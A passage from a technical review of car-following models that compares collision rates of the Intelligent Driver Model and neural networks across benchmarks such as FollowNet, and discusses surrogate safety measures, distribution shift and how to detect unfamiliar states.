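The published paper gives its collision rates per thousand events, while an earlier preprint labels the same figures as percentages. The counts show that "per thousand" is right. The LSTM had 274 collisions in 2,499 DAS1 events, which is 109.64 per thousand and matches the table. The feedforward network's figure on the same data, 116.44, would mean more collisions than events if it were a percentage.

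On NGSIM, the squared errors correspond to typical gap errors of 4.9 m for the LSTM and 7.4 m for the IDM. On DAS1, where the average gap is only about 25 m, they correspond to 8.4 m and 19.2 m. If a follower never collides, its gap can be too short by at most the length of the recorded gap, so most of the IDM's large errors on DAS1 were probably gaps that were far too long. The IDM may have avoided collisions there partly by following too far behind.

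On highD, which covers German motorways, the models had similar errors, and the GHR formula's error was slightly lower than the feedforward network's. The network was slightly more accurate than the IDM but produced 75 collisions.

Gap error is a poor guide to which network is safer. On DAS1, the feedforward network had lower gap error but more collisions than the LSTM. On NGSIM, the LSTM had lower gap error but more collisions, five compared with one, though these counts are too small to mean much. No model collided on Lyft, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the large gaps in that dataset.

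The DDPG model had no collisions and a lower gap error than the IDM on every dataset except highD. But its mean jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was between 7 and 33 m/s³, while the IDM's was at most 0.53 m/s³. At 33 m/s³, acceleration changes by 3.3 m/s² every tenth of a second, which is unlike human driving and would be intolerable for passengers.

### Later benchmarks

*GenFollower* (2024) compares the same five models with a follower controlled by the language model GPT-4, on 100 Waymo events. The feedforward network had the lowest squared gap error, 14.21, but collided in 30 events. The LSTM had an error of 15.68 and two collisions. The GPT-4 follower and the IDM had larger errors, 20.14 and 37.25, but no collisions.

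The feedforward network's 30% collision rate is far above the 4.6% in FollowNet's own Waymo test, although *GenFollower* used FollowNet's training procedure. The difference may come from the choice of the 100 events or from differences between the two trained networks. A collision rate describes one trained network on one set of events, not feedforward networks or LSTMs in general.

In *MetaFollower* (2024), a plain LSTM had a lower squared gap error than the IDM (16.86 against 29.26), but it had 15 collisions in about 609 events and the IDM had none. The study's best model, a hybrid of an LSTM and the IDM, also had no collisions. *CAV-AHDV-CAV* (2024) considers an automated vehicle that follows human-driven vehicles and also takes account of another automated vehicle ahead of them. The LSTM collided in 4.3% of cases, the feedforward network in 2.1%, and a reinforcement learning model in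 0.05%. In the FollowNet totals, by contrast, the LSTM collided less often than the feedforward network.

The ranking of the networks changes from study to study, but ordinary networks keep colliding where the IDM does not. Not every formula prevents collisions, however. When Hou and colleagues simulated 60 recorded stretches of congestion, the IDM and the Gipps model had no collisions, but the optimal velocity model and an extension of it that also responds to the speed difference collided in two. In both models, braking reaches a finite maximum as the gap goes to zero. The same is true of the two-term formula that Abassi and colleagues discovered, which also produced collisions with the leader in some runs.

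### Why a network trained on squared error collides

Squared gap error does not account for how short the real gap was. If the recorded gap is 0.4 m, a simulated gap that is half a metre too short means a collision, yet it adds the same 0.25 m² as it would at 50 m.

Training on squared error can favor a model that collides over one that never does. Suppose one model always keeps 3 m too much distance. It never collides, and its average squared error is 9 m². A second model is perfect in 95% of events, but in the other 5% it ends up 10 m too close behind a leader that the real driver followed at 8 m. It collides in all of those events, yet its average squared error is only 0.05 × 100 = 5 m².

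Nothing in a network's structure makes braking grow as the gap closes, and the recordings contain no collisions and few near misses. The network's response at a gap of 1 m therefore depends mostly on weights fitted to other situations. Rollout training helps somewhat, because the network's own errors can take it into such states during training. But the loss then pushes the follower back toward the recorded gap with a strength that depends on its distance from the recorded position, not its distance from the leader.

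Small uncorrected errors can build up to a collision after a short rollout has ended. With the constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² from the earlier example, a follower that starts 12 m behind its leader would still be more than 6 m behind at the end of a 15 s rollout, but would hit the leader after 22 s.

FollowNet's longer test fits this pattern. When the highD events doubled in length from 15 s to 30 s, the LSTM's collision rate rose from 0.4% to 7.1% (14 of 197 events), and the feedforward network's rose from 4.0% to 8.6%. The IDM, GHR and DDPG still had no collisions.

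The two tests differ in traffic density as well as duration. A car that stays in view for 30 s on a 500 m stretch can average at most 17 m/s, so the longer events contain more dense traffic with short gaps. It's unclear how much of the increase comes from that. The LSTM again had a lower gap error than the IDM, 31.23 compared with 46.84.

The obvious way to reduce collisions is to add a collision penalty to the loss, as *Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments* (2024) does for an LSTM.

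### Why the IDM does not

In the IDM, the desired gap s* is never smaller than the standstill distance s₀, which is 2 m in the earlier examples. The braking term (s*/s)² therefore grows without limit as the actual gap s shrinks toward zero. At a gap of 1 m, the term is at least 4. At 10 cm it is at least 400, which means braking at about 290 m/s².

Albeaik and colleagues proved that this keeps the gap above zero behind any leader that doesn't reverse, for as long as the equations have a solution. Suppose the leader never brakes harder than B. While the follower is closing in, its approach rate then falls at a rate of at least

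a·s₀²/s² − a − B

Adding up the first term over the distance still to be closed gives a·s₀²/s, which becomes infinite as s goes to zero. The follower's approach rate is finite to begin with, so it must reach zero before the gap does. If the follower starts no faster than the leader, the proof gives a simple lower limit:

minimum gap ≥ the smaller of the starting gap and s₀√(a/(a + B))

With a = 0.73 m/s² and a leader that brakes at up to 8 m/s², this is 0.58 m, or the starting gap if that was smaller.

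The catch, as mentioned earlier, is that real brakes have limits. Take a follower at 25 m/s, 40 m behind a stopped vehicle, with the parameters of the first worked example. The desired gap is

s* = 2 + 25 × 1.5 + 25²/(2√(0.73 × 1.67)) = 323 m

The braking term is (323/40)², or about 65, which gives an IDM deceleration of 47 m/s². Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, puts emergency braking on dry roads at about 9 m/s², so no ordinary car can brake as hard as the formula requires.

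A car travelling at 25 m/s can just stop within 40 m by braking constantly at 25²/(2 × 40) = 7.8 m/s². The IDM follower brakes harder than it needs to, slowing to about 14 m/s after half a second, when a real car braking at 8 m/s² would still be travelling at 21 m/s.

### Limited brakes and slow reactions

If the car can brake at 8 m/s² at most, the deceleration the IDM calculates stays above that limit almost until the car stops. The follower therefore brakes as hard as it can for nearly the whole stop and comes to rest about 0.9 m behind the obstacle. At 25 m/s, the car covers 0.9 m in less than 0.04 s, so almost any delay in reacting would cause a collision.

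The table shows the speed at impact if the follower holds 25 m/s during the delay and then brakes at the limit.

| Hardest possible braking | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | No collision | 11.4 m/s | 18.8 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | No collision | 13.6 m/s | 19.6 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 8.1 m/s | 15.5 m/s | 20.4 m/s |

An IDM follower would rarely get into this situation by itself, because it starts slowing down early. A simulation can still create the situation, for example by having another car cut in or by starting a run from a recorded state with a short gap.

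Montanino and colleagues found the same dependence on braking in simulated lines of cars. With the original IDM formula, no cars collided, even when the disturbance grew from car to car. When braking was limited to the values in an international standard for cruise control, collisions occurred, and the first car to crash was always the one directly behind the leader. So the collisions began because the first follower couldn't stop in time, not because the disturbance had grown along the line.

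Whether the IDM collides also depends on its parameters. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, simulated an IDM follower behind a leader that suddenly brakes. With the default parameters, the follower never hit the leader, which Laughter attributes to the very large gaps that the default model keeps. With parameters ranging from timid to aggressive drivers, the follower hit the leader in 30% of 4,200 runs. Unlimited braking would have prevented these collisions, so the simulator presumably limits braking.

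These results show that the claim "the IDM never collides" is true only under certain conditions. It holds for the plain formula with instant reactions and perfect brakes, and often for ordinary recorded events in which nobody had to brake hard. FollowNet's tables don't report each model's hardest braking, so it's unclear whether the IDM stayed within a real car's limits in every event. Its low average jerk suggests that it usually did, but an average could hide a few extreme moments. The benchmark capped the LSTM's acceleration at a fixed limit, so that model couldn't brake arbitrarily hard.

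Adding a delay to the IDM does not necessarily make it more realistic. *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* adds reaction times and estimation errors, but also lets drivers look several vehicles ahead and anticipate how the situation will develop, as real drivers do to compensate for slow reactions. A follower with neither delay nor anticipation crashes too rarely, but adding only the delay probably makes it crash too often. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), which uses the IDM with reaction times to estimate collision rates, warns that the model was designed for traffic flow, not rear-end collisions. The paper treats its estimated rates only as evidence that the risk is not negligible.

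The IDM's caution also makes it less realistic. Jin simulated a follower driving at 120 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, using the parameters of the original paper. The follower began to slow down more than 1,000 m away. Jin calculated that a driver who has a reaction time of 1 s and brakes comfortably needs 366 m to stop. The criticism is a little harsh, since the formula gives a deceleration of only about 0.2 m/s² at 1,000 m, which feels more like easing off the accelerator than braking. Still, few drivers react at all to a red light a kilometre ahead.

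### Near misses

Collisions are rare, and a count says nothing about how close the other runs came. Analysts therefore also use surrogate safety measures, which are quantities that indicate danger without requiring a crash. The simplest is the smallest gap in the run. The two most common others apply when the follower is closing in on the leader:

time to collision = s/Δv

required braking = Δv²/(2s)

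The time to collision is how long the vehicles would take to touch if both kept their speeds. The required braking, often called DRAC (deceleration rate to avoid a crash), is the minimum constant deceleration the follower needs to avoid hitting a leader that keeps its speed.

Time to collision and required braking can give conflicting results. The follower at 25 m/s, 40 m behind a stopped car, has a time to collision of 1.6 s. Laughter lists thresholds of 1.25, 1.5 and 4 s from earlier research, so two of the three would class this moment as safe, yet the driver has to brake almost as hard as the car can. A follower at 1 m/s, 1 m behind a stationary car, has a time to collision of 1 s, which all three thresholds would class as unsafe, but needs only 0.5 m/s² of braking.

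Both measures also miss a follower that is too close but no faster than the leader. In 51% of Laughter's 745,540 frames of Chinese expressway traffic, the follower was no faster than the leader, so the time to collision was undefined and the required braking was zero. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, 15 m apart. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard 1 s later, the follower needs 20 m more road than the leader to stop but has only 15 m, so it crashes.

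Laughter turns this thought experiment into a measure. For every moment, it calculates the smallest gap that would result if the leader braked at once and the follower kept its current acceleration for one reaction time before braking too. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s² for both cars, 14.7% of the frames would lead to a collision. Among the frames with a time to collision of at least 1.5 s, the share was still 14.3%. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions, ranging from 0.3% to 66% across 27 combinations of reaction time and braking. An analyst can use such a measure to compare two models under the same assumptions, but not to say how dangerous either one is.

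Averages of these measures can be badly misleading. FollowNet reports a "minimum" time to collision of 69.5 s for the LSTM on DAS1, where it had 274 collisions. Just before each collision, the time to collision must have been close to zero. The published figures may be averages of each event's minimum, in which case a few events with nearly equal speeds, and therefore enormous values, would keep the average high despite the dangerous events. The share of runs in which the measure falls below a threshold is more informative.

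A longer time to collision isn't necessarily better. FollowNet treats it as safer, which is reasonable for a cruise control system, but a model of human drivers should come as close to the leader as the recorded drivers did, and about as often. If 3% of recorded events include a moment with less than 2 s to collision and the model never produces one, the model is too cautious, even though it has no collisions.

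### A test procedure

A fair test holds both models to the same physical limits, with braking capped at, say, 8 m/s² and no negative speeds. The ban on negative speeds affects the IDM in particular. Jin shows that, with the original parameters, an IDM follower coming to a stop slightly overshoots its standstill distance and would then roll backward.

The analyst should also record the braking that each model output before the cap is applied, because a model that avoids contact only by braking at 47 m/s² would have crashed on a real road.

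Simulators may contain their own safety rules. The experiments in *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) use SUMO's built-in IDM and add a safe-following rule because car-following models are not inherently collision-free. With such a rule switched on, a count of zero collisions may be due more to the simulator than to the model, whether the model is the IDM or a neural network.

The time step can also create false collisions. Jin notes that some common ways of updating speed and position can produce collisions behind a stopped leader even when the model's equations rule them out. Repeating the colliding runs with half the time step will usually reveal this, since a collision that disappears was caused by the numerical calculation.

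The test then needs two kinds of leader. Recorded leaders show how the model handles ordinary traffic. These rollouts should cover the whole event, not just its first 15 s, because drift takes time to build up. FollowNet is a convenient starting point because Chen and colleagues have published its events already split into training, validation and test sets.

Recorded leaders seldom brake hard, so the analyst also has to construct some that do. In a simple set of tests, the leader drives steadily at 10, 20 or 30 m/s and then brakes to a stop at 2, 4, 6 or 8 m/s². Each model should run once from its own steady-state gap and once from a gap that is the same for all models. A model may be safe in the first run merely because it keeps a long distance, so the second run is needed to test how well it brakes. These tests may take a neural network well outside its training data, which is a separate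 problem, but use in a simulator will eventually do the same.

When the gap reaches zero, the analyst notes the time and the approach rate and ends the run. For all other runs, the analyst should record the smallest gap, the shortest time to collision and the highest required braking, alongside the same figures for the real drivers where a recording exists. Training the network several times from different random starting weights is also worthwhile, because collision rates varied so much between benchmarks. If a model behaves randomly, the analyst needs to run each event many times.

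Finally, zero collisions in n runs doesn't mean that the collision probability is zero. If the true probability per run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

which is the upper limit of what the data allow at 95% confidence. For the IDM's 289 NGSIM events, the limit is about 1%. For 100 events, as in *GenFollower*, it is 3%, so the LSTM's two collisions and the IDM's none don't separate the two models.

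The NGSIM comparison is also weaker than it looks. The LSTM collided in five events where the IDM did not, but if both models were equally prone to collisions, the same model would still have all five collisions one time in 16. On DAS1, the LSTM had 274 collisions and the IDM had none. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, even though some of the events probably come from the same drivers and so are not fully independent.

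The IDM had no collisions in FollowNet's test events, which puts the upper limit on its collision rate at about one in 4,000 events. But 12,100 events of 15 s add up to only about 51 hours of driving, so the result is still compatible with one collision every 17 hours, which is far more often than real drivers crash.

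## Testing the models on driving unlike their training data

FollowNet took its test events from the same recordings as its training events, so its results apply to familiar roads. A model used in a traffic simulator will eventually leave its training distribution, the range and frequency of driving states in the data used to fit it.

### How driving can differ from the training data

Some changes put the follower in states that the recordings don't contain. On a German motorway, a model fitted to NGSIM has to drive at 30 m/s, although half of its training rows record speeds below 8 m/s. A car that cuts in can shrink the gap from 40 m to 10 m in one time step. When a leader brakes hard, the approach rate can reach values that appear in few recordings.

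Researchers often remove some driving states from the training data on purpose. A typical filter keeps only events in which the follower stays behind one leader in one lane, which excludes cut-ins. *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* and *Modeling Human-Like Car-Following Behavior* also drop driving below 10 km/h to exclude congestion. A network trained on the remaining data has no examples of stopping at a red light or pulling away from one.

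Drivers may also behave differently at similar speeds and gaps. Liu and He compared 999 events from I-80 with 354 recorded by sensor-equipped trucks between two Chinese cities, and found clearly different driving. They attribute this to the region, but the type of vehicle and the length of the trips could explain it just as well. They then fitted and tested models on each dataset separately. One was a network trained to produce driving that a second network could not distinguish from the recordings. Its squared gap error was lower than the IDM's on the I-80 data (26.61 against 30.03) but higher on the truck data (64.14 against 47.95). The ranking of the two models may therefore change from one road to another, even after refitting, although the small truck dataset may have put the network at a disadvantage.

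Following an automated vehicle could also change how people drive. Wen and colleagues used the Waymo data to extract 264 events in which a person drove behind an automated vehicle and 1,376 in which a person drove behind another human driver. They sorted most of the drivers into two groups by driving style.

| Group | Leader | Drivers | Mean gap (m) | Mean time headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
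| Non-aggressive | Human | 892 | 18.2 | 2.69 |
| Non-aggressive | Automated | 89 | 21.7 | 2.75 |
| Aggressive | Human | 358 | 12.9 | 1.98 |
| Aggressive | Automated | 112 | 14.1 | 2.24 |

In both groups, people kept a longer distance behind automated vehicles. The IDM's fitted time gap T and maximum acceleration a also differed significantly between the two kinds of leader.

The grouping may have produced part of this difference. Wen and colleagues sorted the drivers separately for each kind of leader, and 56% of those behind automated vehicles were classed as aggressive, compared with 29% of those behind humans. With the two groups combined, the average headway is almost the same behind automated vehicles (2.46 s) as behind humans (2.48 s). Of the ten significance tests they ran, only the one on the aggressive drivers' time gap would pass a threshold adjusted for the number of tests. An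 analyst who simulates people behind automated vehicles should therefore refit the model to data on such driving if possible, but shouldn't assume that people always keep a longer gap.

The LSTM was also less accurate than the IDM in this study, although the networks are usually more accurate. Behind automated vehicles, the LSTM's normalised gap error was 0.317 for non-aggressive drivers and 0.299 for aggressive drivers, while the IDM's was 0.273 and 0.259. The LSTM had only about 70 and 90 training events for the two groups, but it also did worse than the IDM on I-80 (0.398 against 0.288), where it had 1,076. It received only the current state at each step, so it may have made little use of its memory.

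A different sampling rate changes a network's input even when the driving is the same. Suppose an LSTM receives the last ten rows of data, and the leader is braking at 4 m/s². At NGSIM's 10 Hz, the leader's speed falls by 3.6 m/s between the first row and the last. At highD's 25 Hz it falls by only 1.4 m/s, so a network trained at 10 Hz would respond as if the leader were braking at 1.6 m/s². The output can also be wrong if the network returns the next speed. If it has learned how much the speed changes in 0.1 s and the simulator applies that change every 0.04 s, the car accelerates 2.5 times as hard as it should.

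The solution is to resample both datasets to 5 Hz before training, by keeping every second NGSIM row and every fifth highD row. The IDM doesn't have this problem because it uses only the current state.

### How a rollout creates its own shift

A model can leave its training distribution even on the road where its data was collected, because small errors during a rollout lead it to states that are not in the data. Its errors are likely to be larger in those states, which takes it even further from the data.

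Research on imitation learning, in which a model learns a task from an expert's recorded actions, has put a limit on this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this result:

model's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

Here T is the number of time steps, not the IDM's time gap, and ε is the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visited. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1. T is squared because the model has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can cause errors in every later step.

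At 0.1 s per step, a 15 s rollout has 150 steps. With ε = 0.001, isolated mistakes would affect 0.15 steps on average, while the formula allows up to 22.5. This is a worst case, but errors can grow this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the same ε, their formula for this example gives about 10 mistakes in 150 steps and 37 in 300, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

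The extra cost grows more slowly with the length of the run if the expert could easily correct the model's mistakes. Suppose ε is the model's error rate in the states it visits itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the run length T. A driver who took over when the car was 2 m too close to the leader would restore the gap within seconds, so u should be small in ordinary following, but it would be large just before a collision.

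This is an argument for training on rollouts, since they measure the error in the states the model itself reaches. But the recordings don't show what the driver would have done in those states. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, a method that collects those actions from an expert. The model drives, the expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, and the training set grows with every round. The drivers filmed on I-80 can't supply these actions, but someone in a driving simulator could.

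The T² result doesn't apply directly to car-following, because acceleration is continuous. A network practically never returns exactly the driver's acceleration, so ε is 1 and the formula sets no useful limit. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof applies to smooth models without complex randomness and assumes the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions.

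Car-following is more favourable in this respect because the equations that turn acceleration into speed and gap are known, so rollout training can use them. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary one-step training limits error growth if the expert's recorded states are sufficiently spread out. Human inattention probably helps here, because a driver who drifts too close and then drops back gives the network an example of recovery that a very steady driver would not.

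### A test across three roads

*A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) directly tests how well models transfer. The researchers trained each model on one of three datasets (I-80, US-101 or highD) and ran rollouts on all three. They used trajectories of at least 30 s and held out 20% of each dataset for testing.

All models received only the current speed, gap and approach rate, so the plain neural network was a feedforward network rather than an LSTM. The third model in the table below is a physics-informed network, which combines a neural network with the IDM.

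The error is the gap RMSE in metres, as a weighted average over the three datasets. Each dataset's weight is the inverse of the error of an IDM calibrated and tested on that dataset, which keeps a difficult road from dominating the average. Three IDMs, each tested on the dataset it was calibrated on, would score 5.311.

| Training data | IDM error | IDM collisions | Plain network error | Plain network collisions | Physics-informed error | Physics-informed collisions |
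|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-80 | 6.218 | 0 | 7.709 | 149 | 9.294 | 108 |
| US-101 | 13.600 | 0 | 8.110 | 127 | 7.371 | 76 |
| highD | 11.934 | 0 | 11.377 | 249 | 8.522 | 162 |

The IDM never collided, whichever road its parameters came from, but its accuracy depended heavily on that road. It was more accurate than every network in the table when its parameters came from I-80, but it was the least accurate model when they came from US-101. In the US-101 case, its error was 68% higher than that of the plain network trained on the same data.

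The averages understate how much worse the models do on other roads, because each average includes the road the model was calibrated on. We can use the weights to exclude that road. The IDM calibrated on US-101 then had on average 3.3 times the error of a locally calibrated IDM on the other two roads. The factor was 2.9 for the IDM from highD and only 1.3 for the one from I-80. The I-80 model had an error of 7.97 m on US-101, compared with 6.99 m for a local calibration, and 6.47 m on highD, compared with 4.72 m.

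It is unclear why the US-101 parameters transferred so badly. One possible cause is the desired speed v₀, which congested data barely determine. If the fit gave 20 m/s and the leader on a German motorway drove at 22 m/s, the follower would fall at least 2 m further behind every second and be 60 m too far back after half a minute. It would not collide, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence that the IDM handled the new road well.

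The plain network's error varied less, from 7.7 to 11.4 m, but it collided more than a hundred times in every case. The version trained on highD had the most collisions, perhaps because fast traffic has few of the short gaps found on the Californian roads. The counts cover all three test sets, so some of the collisions may have happened on the road the network was trained on. The researchers also attribute part of the loss of accuracy to the different recording rates of NGSIM and highD. Resampling the data would have ruled out this cause.

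The researchers' own method, the small network that imitates a language model, had the lowest error, 5.585, and no collisions. On I-80 its error was 5.44 m, higher than the local IDM's. On the other two roads its errors were 7.01 and 4.76 m, which nearly matched those of the local IDMs.

These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose the range of its training situations after studying the distributions of speed, gap and relative speed in all three datasets, which gave it an advantage over models trained on one road. The method's simplest version scored 6.366, slightly worse than the IDM from I-80. Filtering out inconsistent answers improved the score to 6.285, and penalising responses with the wrong sign improved it to 5.832. Penalising string instability improved it further.

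It is sensible to recalibrate the IDM for a new road. This requires less than a minute of recorded driving if the recording contains the right situations, whereas a neural network would normally need data from many vehicles.

### Where the IDM itself breaks down

Some states cause the IDM to fail whatever its calibration. Suppose a follower is standing still, so v = 0. Every part of the desired gap that depends on speed is then zero, which leaves s* = s₀. The empty-road term (v/v₀)^δ is zero too, and the formula reduces to

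acceleration = a [1 − (s₀/s)²]

If the gap s is smaller than s₀, this acceleration is negative and the stationary car starts to reverse. With a = 0.73 m/s² and s₀ = 2 m, a gap of 1.5 m gives −0.57 m/s². A gap of 10 cm gives −291 m/s², so in a simulator with 0.1 s steps the car would be going backwards at 29 m/s after one step. The "max" that repaired the original formula doesn't prevent this, because the quantity it limits is already zero.

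Cars following the IDM rarely stop this close to the leader, but Albeaik and colleagues point out that lane changes and on-ramps can create such states in a simulator. Starting a simulation from recorded positions can also create them, since one of the drivers near Ann Arbor stopped just over half a metre behind the leader.

The reversing car can also speed up without limit. Albeaik and colleagues write the empty-road term with the absolute value of the speed, so it also pushes the car backwards once the car is reversing faster than v₀. The speed then reaches minus infinity in a finite time, after which the equations have no solution. This takes about 1.06 s in one of their simulations, which starts with a gap of 1 m.

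That simulation uses a desired speed, v₀, of only 1 m/s. The general proof also requires v₀ to be below s₀/(1.01T), or about 1.3 m/s for s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise at ordinary desired speeds. Reversing, though, can happen with any parameters.

Albeaik and colleagues compare several repairs:

- **Treat negative speeds as zero when moving the car, but let the model's internal speed go negative.** The car stays put but then waits too long. At a gap of 1 m behind a stationary leader, the internal speed falls by 2.2 m/s every second. If the leader moves off after 2 s, the follower needs at least another 6 s to bring its internal speed back to zero.
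- **Limit the deceleration as well.** A solution now always exists, but the follower can drive through the leader. In their example it starts at 5 m/s, 1.5 m behind a stationary vehicle, and can brake at only 1 m/s². A real car with such brakes would crash too.
- **Fade out the braking term near standstill.** The car can no longer reverse, but the formula now always tells a stationary car to move forward. At a gap of 1 m, with the fade starting at 0.1 m/s, it would creep toward a parked leader at about 2 cm/s.
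- **Set the acceleration to zero whenever the car is stationary and the gap is below s₀.** The car waits and moves off as soon as it has enough room. This rule keeps the proven minimum gap and needs no extra parameter.

The last repair seems the best for most simulators, combined with the usual rule that stops the car at zero speed.

The IDM fails differently when a car cuts in at speed, because it brakes much harder than necessary. Suppose the follower drives at 25 m/s and a car moving at 22 m/s enters the lane 10 m ahead. With the parameters of the worked example, the desired gap is 73 m and the IDM brakes at 39 m/s². If the other car kept its speed, braking at 0.45 m/s² would avoid a collision, and real drivers often accept such a gap for a while. Albeaik and colleagues mention an Enhanced IDM, which other researchers developed to prevent this overreaction in multi-lane traffic.

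### Checking a model before using it

An analyst can easily find the IDM's problem at standstill by putting numbers into its formula, but has to run a neural network on many states to search for comparable problems.

The analyst first maps the training data by dividing speed, gap and approach rate into intervals, for example 2 m/s, 5 m and 1 m/s wide, and counting how many different vehicles appear in each combination. Counting rows would be misleading because a car waiting at a red light for a minute adds 600 rows but only one example of a driver. In combinations with fewer than, say, five vehicles, the network's predictions are mostly guesswork.

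The analyst then computes the model's acceleration at every point of a similar grid, including the empty parts. The grid should extend beyond ordinary following. For example, the language-model method above used training situations with relative speeds of at most 5 m/s, which excludes a car approaching a stationary queue at 20 m/s.

An LSTM also needs a plausible history for each test point. Ten identical rows are implausible when the gap is closing, because the gap must have been larger earlier. If the gap is now 20 m and both cars have held their speeds while closing at 5 m/s, the row from 0.9 s earlier should show a gap of 24.5 m. Repeating the test with a leader that has just begun to brake shows whether the history changes the model's output sensibly.

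Next come the signs of the responses. If everything else stays the same, the acceleration should

- rise, or at least not fall, as the gap grows (f_s ≥ 0);
- fall, or at least not rise, as the follower's speed grows (f_v ≤ 0);
- fall, or at least not rise, as the approach rate grows (f_Δv ≤ 0).

The most dangerous violation is when the model brakes less at a smaller gap. The analyst can find these cases by comparing neighbouring grid points or by computing the derivatives with automatic differentiation, as in the stability analysis. Comparing points a metre apart is often more useful, because a derivative can pick up tiny ripples that don't affect the driving.

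This test would have exposed two faults described earlier. The original IDM brakes behind a leader that is pulling away, and the NOVA formula with the time-to-collision term adds a forward push just before an impact.

Some violations are acceptable. A weak response at a gap of 15 m and equal speeds may be realistic, as it is after a lane change, but a weak response at 5 m with the gap closing quickly is not. In the Knowledge-Informed study, penalising responses to gap and approach rate that had the wrong sign cut the error by about 7%, which suggests that such inconsistencies also make rollouts less accurate.

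A response can have the right sign and still be too weak. At each grid point where the gap is closing, the analyst can compare the model's braking with the required braking, Δv²/(2s). At a gap of 20 m and an approach rate of 15 m/s, the follower needs to brake at 5.6 m/s². If the network brakes at only 3 m/s², it will have to brake even harder later and may not have enough room.

The grid can't show how errors build up over time, so the last step is a set of scripted rollouts. The braking leaders from the collision tests belong here, together with:

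- a cut-in at 5, 10 and 20 m, with the new leader slower than, as fast as and faster than the follower;
- a stationary queue that the follower approaches at motorway speed;
- a start from standstill with a gap below s₀;
- a leader that leaves the lane, so that the road ahead is empty;
- the same run at two different sampling rates.

Driving on an empty road is an easy test case to overlook. Many datasets exclude gaps above 85 or 100 m, so a network's training data may include no examples of it. The network also has no built-in limit on its speed like the desired speed v₀ in the IDM.

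### Recognising unfamiliar states during a simulation

Scripted tests can't cover everything that can happen in a long simulation, so the analyst can add a warning that marks states unlike the training data. A common method is to train an ensemble of, say, five copies of the network from different random starting weights. All five fit the training data, so they should agree in familiar states, and disagreement can signal an unfamiliar one, though they may still agree there. Another method measures the distance from the current state to the nearest training states, after rescaling speed, gap and approach rate to comparable ranges.

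A useful warning has to distinguish between two sources of uncertainty identified by Zhang and colleagues: the natural variability of drivers and data that cover too few situations. If drivers in dense traffic keep gaps of anywhere from 10 to 25 m, the model's predictions there will often be wrong, even though the training data cover those conditions well. A warning triggered by this variability will go off all the time.

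Most of the recent evidence on such warnings comes from trajectory prediction, where a network forecasts a vehicle's path from its past movement and surroundings. This evidence gives little reason to trust ensembles to provide them. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, predicted 5 s of driving in the highD data with a model that includes an LSTM. The correlation between the ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its actual error was 0.33, so the uncertainty accounted for only about 11% of the variation in error. Randomly switching off parts of a single network, which takes less computation, gave a correlation of 0.34. The ensemble did reduce the average position error, from 0.56 to 0.44 m.

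Chugh and Dorn also adjusted the size of the predicted regions on a separate set of 685 examples until 95% of them contained the vehicle's true position. On the test data, the ensemble's regions contained it 95.4% of the time. This method, conformal prediction, is reliable as long as new data resemble the examples used for the adjustment. The test vehicles came from the same German motorways, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on another road, where a warning of uncertainty matters most.

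*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tested whether different scores could recognise unfamiliar scenes. It reports the probability that an unfamiliar scene scores higher than a familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance. For scenes from new cities and in new weather, two ensembles of five models reached only 52.1% and 50.9%, slightly less than the corresponding single models.

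The paper's own method trains another network to predict the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half. It then measures how much the prediction error would change the network's last layer if training continued. The table compares this score with the best of the older methods in each test.

| Unfamiliar scenes | Best older method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| New cities and weather | 56.8% | 71.0% |
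| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds | 70.8% | 79.2% |

High speeds are the closest equivalent in car-following to a change of road type. The best older method there estimates how densely the training data surround a scene, and is related to the distance method. This suggests that distance works tolerably well when the change shows up directly in a quantity such as speed.

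The new method has its own weakness. In the tests with turns and high speeds, it often scored unfamiliar scenes lower than familiar ones, and the results varied between training runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not converged properly. An analyst can't set an alarm without knowing in advance whether a high or a low score means danger.

In a driving simulator, the same method was much better at recognising collisions one second ahead, scoring 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts. But half of those test runs ended in a collision, and a larger share of alarms would be false if collisions were rarer. For example, if one run in a hundred is dangerous, a warning that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will be correct in only about 8% of its alarms.

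Some researchers watch the errors over time instead of judging each moment separately. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) warns that predictions in unfamiliar traffic often look plausible and come with no increase in stated uncertainty. A long-established method for detecting such a change, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + current error − allowance)

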